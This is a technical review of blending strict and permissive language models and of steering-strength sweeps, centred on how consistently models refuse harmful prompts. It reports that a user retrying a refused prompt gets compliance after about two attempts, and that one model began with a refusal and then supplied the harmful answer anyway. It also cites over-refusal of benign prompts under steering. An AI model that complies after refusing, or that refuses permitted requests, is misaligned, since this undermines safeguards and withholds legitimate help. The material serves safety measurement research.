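$$Z_t=\sum_v p_{\text{strict}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}\;p_{\text{permissive}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}$$

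where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. For settings between 0 and 1, $Z_t$ equals 1 if the models agree exactly and is smaller if they disagree. Its value depends on the text so far, so different responses go through different divisions. The exact mixture instead divides every response to a request by one constant, $Z$. *PoEM* (2026) states the relation between them:

$$\pi_{\text{exact}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{token}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

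For example, suppose a strict model starts its response with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and a permissive model does so with probability 0.1. Otherwise, they start with "Sure". After "Sure", the strict model continues cautiously with probability 0.9 and the permissive model does so with probability 0.1. Otherwise, they continue bluntly. After "Sorry", both models write the same thing.

With equal weights, "Sorry" and "Sure" each have a product of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$, so token-level mixing refuses 50% of the time. The exact mixture also depends on how much the models disagree after "Sure". The cautious and blunt continuations each add another factor of 0.3, so each full response has a product of 0.09. The three products add up to 0.48, and the probability of refusal is 0.3/0.48, or 62.5%.

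| Response | Coin toss per request | Token-level mixing | Exact geometric mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| "Sure", then cautious | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| "Sure", then blunt | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

In this example, token-level mixing gives the same result for probabilities and logits only because the numbers are symmetric. The gap between token-level mixing and the exact mixture depends on the request. If the models disagreed after "Sorry" instead of after "Sure", the exact mixture would refuse 37.5% of the time, while token-level mixing would still refuse 50% of the time. These gaps could cancel when averaged over a set of requests.

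Token-level mixing can be more orderly than the exact mixture. Suppose both models start with "Sorry" half the time but disagree after "Sure" as before. Token-level mixing then refuses 50% of the time at every setting. The exact mixture refuses 62.5% of the time at the middle setting and 50% at each end, so its settings are not nested.

Chan and colleagues found a large gap between token-level mixing and the exact mixture in a small experiment with GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both physicists and authors, and scored 200 completions. Token-level mixing gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for a favorite physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the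 exact mixture and 0.090 for the token-level one.

*PoEM* found that the gap between token-level mixing and the exact mixture made little practical difference. It drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts by token-level mixing and reweighted them to match the exact mixture. The reweighting barely changed the average reward, and in all six settings tested the exact mixture was further from the paper's target than the token-level one. *PoEM* compared average rewards and Chan and colleagues compared the probabilities of individual responses, so the two findings are compatible, but neither paper measured refusal.

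Sampling from the exact mixture is also difficult. Chan and colleagues approximated it by generating many partial responses in parallel and reweighting and resampling them as they grew. Alami and colleagues trained a model to sample from the mixture directly, but performance declined after the first round of training.

### Tests of DeRa

Liu and colleagues tested DeRa by comparing its mixtures with models they had retrained at the corresponding penalties. In a toy task, they trained T5-small, a language model, to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The mixtures received about as much reward as the retrained models and produced a similar spread of lengths.

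Liu and colleagues then trained the larger T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts and tried six settings from 0.5 to 10 on 1,000 posts. Google's PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries. The mixtures and the retrained models won at similar rates against the reference model, even at settings above 1. But as the setting rose, the mixtures and the retrained models differed more in how often they gave the human-preferred summary a higher probability than the rejected one. The researchers attribute this to a weaker approximation outside the range between the endpoints.

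For chat, they mixed two versions of the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7b at eleven settings from 0 to 2. GPT-4 scored the responses to MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The score at 0.5 was close to the best, so they retrained the model with double the penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original aligned model. It solved 30% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 13% for the original aligned model and 36% for the reference model. Doubling the penalty therefore kept most of the benefit of alignment for conversation and lost much less mathematical ability. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits gave worse results.

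These comparisons don't show whether a mixture and a retrained model respond the same way to a given request. The evidence on safety is the single prompt about a fake credit card, with one response printed at each setting.

### Flexible Realignment and a sudden change

Zhu and colleagues developed two methods that avoid running two full models. One trains a single model to reproduce the mixed logits, which fixes the setting in its weights. They used it to blend a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with DeepScaleR, a version that reasons more briefly. At a setting of 0.5, the blended model used 17% fewer tokens than the DeepSeek model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 38.3%, higher than that of either original model (30.0% and 37.5%). On the other two mathematics tests, its accuracy fell between those of the original models.

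The other method keeps the blend adjustable. It adds a trained copy of the model's bottom layer, runs each input with and without the copy, and mixes the two sets of logits. Zhu and colleagues used this method to blend slow and fast reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, sampling eight answers to each problem.

| Setting | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
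|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (slow) | 51.7% | 10,576 | 87.8% | 3,667 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 9,942 | 88.0% | 3,073 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 8,718 | 86.4% | 2,291 |
| 0.75 | 11.3% | 712 | 70.9% | 480 |
| 1 (fast) | 11.3% | 619 | 70.4% | 440 |

Most of the change happens between 0.5 and 0.75. As with refusing, the first few tokens can largely commit the model to reasoning at length. The jump may just mean that most problems have thresholds in this range.

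The averages rule out one explanation for the MATH-500 results at 0.5, that the blend drew each response at random from one endpoint or the other. If it had, an average of 2,291 tokens would mean that 57% of responses came from the slow end, and accuracy would have been about 80% instead of the measured 86%. So either individual responses were intermediate, or the model gave short answers mostly on problems it could solve with them. On AIME 2024, which has far fewer problems, the same calculation predicts 44% accuracy, close to the measured 43%, so a random draw remains possible there. The eight answers per problem could have shown which explanation is right, but Zhu and colleagues report only averages over all the problems.

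On one problem, the model used 2,192 tokens at a setting of 0, 1,693 at 0.5, 720 at 0.6 and 429 at 1. It answered correctly at 0.5 and 0.6 but incorrectly at 1. These results come from a single response at each setting, but they suggest that a blend can produce intermediate reasoning as well as switch between two modes.

Zhu and colleagues also blended versions of chat models from before and after alignment training. As the setting went from 0 to 2 on Qwen2.5-7B, the MT-Bench score for the first turn of a conversation rose from 7.43 to 8.51, while the score for the second turn fell from 7.01 to 5.58. They did not test refusal.

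### Starting under one behavior and finishing under another

Averaging probabilities at every token amounts to tossing a new coin for each token, so unlike a single coin toss for each request, it can change behavior partway through a response. Each model also has to continue text that the other may have written. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) notes that a token one model favors may be unlikely under the other, which shifts the text away from what the other model would normally continue. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", a response that starts with "Sure" continues bluntly 50% of the time under token-level mixing, compared with 82% under a single coin toss, where it probably came from the permissive model.

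Averaging logits suppresses tokens to which either model gives very low probability, which should make abrupt changes rarer. It also leaves most next-token distributions almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues mixed a student and a teacher model on mathematics problems with one fixed weight and measured how far each next-token distribution moved from the student's. At the end of training, the median KL divergence was about 0.0000001, while a fifth of positions moved by 0.008 or more. If strict and permissive models are similar, a few tokens where they disagree determine most of the effect of changing the weight. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the weight with the disagreement at each token, but uses the mixture as a training target and not to generate responses.

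*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides direct evidence that responses change course. Its method mixes a small safe model's token probabilities with another model's for the first few tokens of a response, and the other model then finishes alone. With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct started with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens to suppress these reversals, but they don't report how often they happened. The reversals occur partly because the method stops mixing partway through the response, which DeRa does not do.

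This failure can also distort refusal rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts rose from 30% with almost no mixing to 93% with three mixed steps. Chawla and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, so a response that apologized and then complied would count as a refusal. In a separate sweep of the mixing weight, the average refusal rate on harmful prompts leveled off by a weight of 0.5, while the average over-refusal rate stayed near 20% throughout.

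*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) provides a baseline for the opposite order, in which a response starts by complying and then declines. In seven unblended models that always chose the most likely token, this happened in 31 of 8,512 refusals, or 0.36%. Three of the models produced 30 of the 31, and the refusal typically began about 22 tokens into the response. A much higher rate at a middle setting would be evidence that blending causes this switch. The baseline doesn't cover responses that refuse first and then comply, like DeepSeek-Math's.

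## How often unblended models change their decisions

Unblended models also sometimes refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so some inconsistency at a middle setting is normal. In a test of four small open models at a sampling temperature of 1, two runs of the same harmful prompt led to different decisions about 6% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. These differences were concentrated on borderline requests. A blend that makes more requests borderline will therefore change its decisions more often, even if its policy is orderly.

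### Twenty runs of 876 harmful prompts

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. Changing the seed gives a fresh random draw of tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial refusal or compliance.

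A prompt counts as flipping if its responses don't all get the same label. The table's first two columns show flips between repeated runs at one temperature. The third also includes flips between temperatures.

| Model | Flips, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flips, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Flips, all 20 runs | Mean stability index | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
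| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

The stability index of a prompt $p$ is the share of its responses that carry its most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(p)=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the total, which is 20 in the table. The index is 1 if all the labels agree and about a third if they split evenly three ways. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, so most of the prompts that flipped did so rarely.

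Flip rates rise with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to differ. The rate at which two runs disagree is easier to compare across studies. If five runs split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Larsen's flip rates and stability indices for each temperature limit how common each split could have been. They imply that two runs at temperature 1 disagreed on about 6% of prompts for Gemma and 12% to 13% for Llama. At temperature 0, two runs disagreed on about 2% to 6% of prompts across the four models.

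These models' decisions were much more consistent between runs than chance would produce. If Llama had refused every prompt with the same 79% probability, its decisions would have differed between two runs about a third of the time.

Even so, occasional flips matter to someone trying to get around a refusal. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant response in 20 runs. For the median combination, a user would need about two attempts to get compliance.

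Large commercial models also flip. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at their default sampling settings. Whenever a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful test sets, Jordan sent it four more times in new conversations. In 399 of 4,518 cases, or about 9%, the model refused in some of the new conversations but not in others. This isn't directly comparable with Larsen's flip rates, because Jordan repeated only prompts that the model had already refused once.

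### Sampling temperature is not a strictness dial

Larsen tested only unblended models, and sampling temperature works differently from the four dials that blend behaviors. Temperature divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and at temperature 1 the model refuses one request 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. At temperature 0.3, it refuses the first 99.9% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. Lowering the temperature pushes each decision toward its more likely outcome, while a strictness dial is meant to push every decision in the same direction.

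The rise in flips with temperature therefore doesn't predict what happens between a strict and a permissive endpoint. It is even less informative about the "safety temperature" of Sun and colleagues' router, because changing that setting could alter a decision even if the model always picked the most likely token.

Testing a blend only at temperature 0 would also hide borderline decisions. A request with a 51% chance of refusal at temperature 1 would look as settled as one with a 99% chance.

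### Flips gather on borderline requests

Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable in Larsen's test. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests. Their mean stability index was 0.57, and 89% were unstable. The index was 0.86 for hacking prompts and 0.99 for the 15 prompts about self-harm, none of which was unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

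Within each model, prompts with more compliant responses were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is partly arithmetic, because the models refused most prompts every time, so any compliance usually meant that a model had changed its decision.

Two runs on the same request disagree most often when the probability of refusal is one half. Changing the setting can bring many requests close to that probability. In the made-up example below, a strict model handles 100 requests. A middle setting lowers the log-odds of refusing each one by 4, as in the simple odds model of steering.

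| Requests | Refusals, strict | Disagreement, strict | Refusals, middle | Disagreement, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly dangerous | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 98% | 4% |
| 40 that could serve good or bad ends | 98% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 that only sound risky | 50% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| All 100 | 89% | 11% | 60% | 22% |

Disagreement between runs doubles, but the settings are nested and the requests stay in the same order. If refusals were random at the same 60% rate, two runs would disagree on 48% of requests. More disagreement at a middle setting is therefore not enough to show erratic behavior.

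### Some flips come from the judge

Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. In the most common disagreement, which occurred on 1,580 responses, the Llama judge labeled the response a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it a partial refusal. When Larsen kept only the responses the judges agreed on, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, because judges also tend to disagree about responses that really are borderline.

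The flip rate also depends heavily on how partial refusals are counted. Across the four models, it averaged 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial refusals as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. So for more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model only alternated between full and partial refusals.

The Claude judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 of the prompts. The judge's labels varied on 9 of these, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature were not changes in the model's behavior. For Llama, the labels varied on 1 of 643 such prompts. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

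### Why decisions can change without random sampling

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why they often aren't. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. The response to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

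The company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

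Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only where the top two candidates are nearly tied. The first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses, so a divergence after 100 tokens will usually come too late to change that decision. This would explain why wording changes much more often than decisions do. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran tests of encoded prompts at temperature 0. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs, depending on the test, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped. The flips nearly canceled out, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts moved by at most two percentage points.

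Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found a lower rate in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. At temperature 0, changes in batching altered 0.51% of the automatically scored labels on safety prompts. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals worded differently. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39% and was highest in models whose wording changed most between batches.

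Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. The labels of 22 changed again with standard software, and none changed with software whose output doesn't depend on batching. This is good evidence that batching caused these changes, but the test covered only one software version, one type of hardware and three small models.

Models that reason at length before responding may be more sensitive to small numerical differences, since an early difference has more text in which to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, not refusal, across different hardware setups. At one common numerical precision, the standard deviation of accuracy across setups was 4 to 13 percentage points for two reasoning models and under 3 points for two non-reasoning models.

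*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how harmful and useful they were. For one model, the standard deviation between repeated responses to the same prompt averaged 0.21. When the researchers fixed the written reasoning and resampled only the final response, the standard deviation fell to 0.11, and it also fell in the three other models tested. Much of the variation therefore arises during the reasoning.

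### Rewording the request

Rewording a request can affect refusals far more than rerunning it does. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of local services in several wordings. One wording that asked for a list never led to a refusal, while two that asked for advice or for a provider to trust led to refusals 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since asking whom to trust isn't quite the same request as asking for a list.

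A model with a high average refusal rate can still be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that wasn't refused.

Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of roughly 10,000 harmless prompts at temperature 0. By their measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure takes the five accepted prompts most similar to each refused one and scores how differently the model processes them from the refused prompt. An average score of 0.75 or more counts as severe. The mean scores were 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, so the cutoff turned a modest difference into a very large one. The measure also doesn't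 directly count how often two paraphrases of the same request get opposite decisions.

The instructions around a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse harmless classification tasks more often when the prompt did not require an answer. The effect was strong for judging whether a text was offensive and nearly absent for judging whether one sentence followed from another.

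In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked models 36 questions about biological research under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The refusal rate changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. These are changes in average rates, so they don't measure how many decisions on individual questions changed.

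General sensitivity to wording can also be mistaken for the effect of a deliberate change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. This figure alone doesn't show gender bias, because paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing two dial settings has the same problem, because some decisions would change between two runs at the same setting.

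## Sweeps of steering strength that report averages

Researchers usually test a steering vector with a sweep. They fix the vector and the layer, raise the coefficient in steps, run the model on the same test set at each step, and plot how often it refuses or shows some other behavior. In most sweeps, weak steering changes little, stronger steering produces the intended behavior, and very strong steering ruins the text. The raw data include a label for every request at every coefficient, so they could show which requests changed and in what direction, but the published results are mostly averages. An average limits how inconsistent a setting can be, but the limit is loosest when the model refuses about half of the requests.

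### Selectivity along eleven refusal vectors

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steers Gemma-2-9B with eleven vectors, each derived from a different kind of request that a model might decline. Some come from harmful requests and others from requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The paper tests every vector on the same 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, using the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. The table shows refusal rates for two of the vectors.

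| Coefficient | Safety vector, harmful prompts | Safety vector, benign prompts | Incomplete-request vector, harmful prompts | Incomplete-request vector, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

The gap between harmful and benign prompts was widest at a coefficient of 10, where it was 65 to 74 percentage points, depending on the vector. At a coefficient of 60, it was under 5 points for seven of the vectors but 26 to 47 points for the other four. The same coefficient can therefore be a moderate setting for one vector and an extreme one for another.

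Steering was much less selective on Llama-3-8B. Without steering, the model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones, a gap of 18 points. The widest gap at any strength tested was 30 points. At the strongest setting, nine of the eleven vectors made the model refuse at least 90% of both groups.

The Gemma results may also show a reversal, but the evidence depends on a doubtful baseline. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half the prompts in each group. If it did, steering toward refusal cut refusals of benign prompts from 50% to between 20% and 29%. The model would then have started answering at least 21 benign prompts that it had refused before, so the settings would not be nested. But the Llama test set had the same design, and the measured rates there were 26% for benign prompts and 44% for the other group. If Gemma's baseline on benign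 prompts was also about 26%, the averages show no sign of a reversal.

Two tables in the paper give slightly different results for Gemma at a coefficient of 100. For the incomplete-request vector, one lists refusal rates of 92% for harmful prompts and 94% for benign ones, and the other lists 98% and 88%. Random sampling or a recalculated vector could explain the discrepancy. In either case, small gaps between such rates are weak evidence of a real difference.

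The researchers also steered Llama with vectors built by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler features. At the highest strength of the vector for requests to assist crime, the model refused 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. The paper describes both rates as rising steadily with strength, but for this vector the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 60% to 55%, then rose to 59%. A chart of the combined refusal rate would not show that the model was refusing benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

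Refusals can give users different reasons even when refusal rates are equal. In a sample of 25 prompts, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI when it was steered with the vector from requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when it was steered with the vector from inappropriate topics.

### Refusal that peaks and collapses

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* steered two small Qwen3 models toward refusal with a single feature. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, steering raised the 4-billion-parameter model's refusal of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95.0%. Its refusal of safe requests rose from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the gap between the two shrank from 65 points to 43. The gap also shrank on the other two test sets. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew on two test sets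 and barely changed on the third. So a middle setting is not always more selective than no steering.

These results come from the peak, at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5, before refusal of unsafe requests collapsed. On XSTest, the larger model refused 26.5% more of the unsafe requests at the peak than without steering, so at least that many refusals were new. Because nearly all refusals disappeared at higher coefficients, about a quarter of the unsafe requests must have changed label at least twice. The model always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

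But the second change may partly reflect a rise in unusable text. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so garbled text usually counted as an answer, and the refusal rate can't distinguish it from harmful assistance. In the control experiment, steering the larger model with a random feature cut refusal of unsafe XSTest requests from 68.5% to 2.3%. A random feature is unlikely to target refusal specifically, and the researchers attribute the drop to general disruption, which could also explain much of the collapse at high coefficients.

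### Smooth, abrupt and suppressive responses in an agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) varied steering strength for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The agent ran on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with many expert sub-networks, and the steering acted on the model's internal state, not its router. In each of 50 scenarios, the agent could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. The table gives averages per scenario for two of the vectors.

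| Vector and coefficient | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no calls of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy, 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy, 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tool use, 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

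The autonomy vector shows all three regions. At a coefficient of 1, the agent asked slightly more questions than before, though the difference could be due to chance. At 2 and 3, it mostly acted without asking. At 5, it stopped using tools. Deference followed a similar curve with a narrower usable range. Yap calls this pattern a smooth inverted U.

Yap calls the response to the tool-use vector a phase transition. The share of scenarios with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58% as the coefficient went from 0 to 2, then fell to 26% at 3, where the agent mostly searched the web. This is limited evidence of an abrupt change because Yap tested only three strengths of this vector. The pattern also depends on the measure, since the average number of calls other than questions rose at every step.

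That average hides very uneven behavior. Yap reports an effect size (the difference between the means divided by their pooled standard deviation) of only 0.39 for the rise from 0.30 to 4.00 calls. This implies that when the average was 4.00, the standard deviation across the 50 scenarios was about 13 calls. The spread can be that large only if the agent made more than 40 calls in at least one scenario. It made none in 13 others.

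The persistence and risk-taking vectors only suppressed behavior. The agent asked fewer questions but didn't reliably do more on its own. However, Yap counts any run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the agent does nothing. By this measure, the persistence vector had a larger effect on autonomy than the autonomy vector did (effect sizes of 1.29 and 0.94).

### Where the usable range lies

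In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the strength at which steering starts to work. They steered models toward refusal with one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time, testing nine coefficients from 0 to 20 on 100 prompts about safety-related topics. They defined a feature's onset as the lowest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, none of the 100 features reached onset at a coefficient of 1 or below. Onset came at 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one, while the other 12 never reached onset. In Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features reached onset in a layer about halfway through the model, compared with 54 of 100 in a layer near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features reached onset in both layers tested, typically at a coefficient of 5.

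The onset describes the average across prompts, which differs from the threshold at which the model changes its response to a particular request. A 10-point rise in the average refusal rate could mean that the model started refusing 10 of the 100 prompts. It could also mean that the model started refusing 30 prompts and answering 20 it had previously refused, or that every prompt became 10 points more likely to be refused.

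The usable range also depends on the behavior. Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors on Llama-3.1-8B with coefficients from 1 to 20 in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). Most traits peaked at low to moderate coefficients, but a few formatting habits kept getting stronger as the coefficient rose. Impersonations of public figures did worst, and their quality declined early.

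Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompting the model to adopt each behavior. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits and 51.4 on public figures, while prompting scored 87.9 and 89.1. They conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the facts needed to play a particular person. The ranking of the other categories is less certain, because personality traits outscored persona archetypes such as pirates in this comparison, 90.8 to 67.1, but had lower peaks in the sweep.

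Comparing two curves at a single steering strength can be misleading. Pinto calculated the ratio of steering's effect in an agent loop to its effect in ordinary chat. In all five cases he scored, the ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. For one version of OLMo-2-7B, it ranged from 3.9 to 0.6. Researchers who each tested this model at one coefficient could therefore disagree about whether the agent loop amplifies or weakens steering.

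### How studies handle garbled responses

Near the upper end of the usable range of steering strengths, some responses are garbled. Researchers can discard these, count them as one of the existing outcomes, or give them their own label, and the choice can change the shape of the curve.

Khan and colleagues discarded responses that were extremely short, highly repetitive or very improbable under the unsteered model, which removed about 24% of the data in one layer. This filtering can raise the measured refusal rate even when the model refuses no additional requests. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests without steering. With steering it refuses the same 40, but 24 of its 60 answers are garbled. Discarding those 24 raises the refusal rate to 40 out of 76, or 53%, and this 13-point rise is enough to count as an onset. The effect on the study's results may be small, since most onsets were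 at coefficients of 5 or below and garbled text is more common at higher ones.

Discarding responses also makes each setting's average cover a different set of requests. Pinto kept only coherent responses, and at one coefficient 8 of about 200 prompts remained, so a single prompt could move the average by more than 12 points. In another case, steering's effect on refusal in the agent loop was almost complete at a coefficient of 30 but had vanished by 43, after the text broke down. The fitted curve followed the fall instead of the rise, and implied that the agent loop raised the curve's midpoint by 20. The points where the measured responses crossed the halfway level implied that it lowered the midpoint by 4. Pinto excluded this case from his conclusions.

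Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built a steering vector from a model trained to write insecure code and found that it made another model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Their misalignment rate was the share of all prompts whose responses were both harmful and reasonably coherent. The rate rose with the steering coefficient, then fell as the text degraded. Because garbled responses counted the same as safe ones, the fall doesn't mean that the model had become more cautious.

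Automatic filters also miss broken text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a Gemma model with a feature that made it speak as "we" at negative coefficients. At −400, all 36 responses did so, and the filter flagged only 14% of them as degenerate. But the text was mostly useless because it was so repetitive. Distinct words made up 24% of it on average, compared with about 67% at moderate coefficients.

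Refusal classifiers become less reliable in the same range. Khan and colleagues compared their phrase-matching classifier with an independent judge on 160 responses. Their labels matched on 78% of responses overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. The classifier missed 34 of the 80 refusals, often because the model had declined without using a standard phrase.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal fluency. It searches for the coefficient at which average fluency reaches a chosen target, then estimates the trait score there from the nearest results on either side. This comparison is fair, but it omits results at other steering strengths. Because the fluency target is an average, a score of 75 out of 100 could mean that every response is slightly awkward or that a quarter of them are unreadable.

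Researchers testing coherence should label garbled text separately and report how often it occurs at each setting. If the response to a request changes across settings from an answer to a refusal and then to garbled text, only the first change concerns the model's policy on refusal.

### What an average implies about individual requests

Suppose a model gives one response per request at each setting, and refuses a share $r_1$ of requests at one setting and $r_2$ at a stricter one. Some requests may have changed in the wrong direction, refused at the first setting but answered at the stricter one. Their share is at least the larger of $0$ and $r_1-r_2$, and at most the smaller of $r_1$ and $1-r_2$.

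These limits can be tight. When the coefficient of Gemma's safety vector went from 10 to 30, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 95% to 97%, so the model can have switched in the wrong direction, from refusing to answering, on at most 3% of them. Refusal of benign prompts rose from 25% to 59%, which allows wrong-way switches on anywhere from 0% to 25%. In the worst case, the model answered every benign prompt it had refused at 10 and refused a different 59%. A smooth curve of average refusal rates between the two settings wouldn't rule this out.

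An average also limits how often repeated runs disagree. If $p$ is the probability that the model refuses a particular request and $r$ is the average of $p$ over the test set, then

$$\text{average disagreement between two runs}=2r(1-r)-2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance measures how much the refusal probability differs between requests. If every request has the same probability, as in a lottery, the variance is zero and disagreement is as high as the average refusal rate $r$ allows. If the model always makes the same decision when given the same request, the variance is $r(1-r)$ and disagreement is zero. A sweep estimates $r$ but not the variance.

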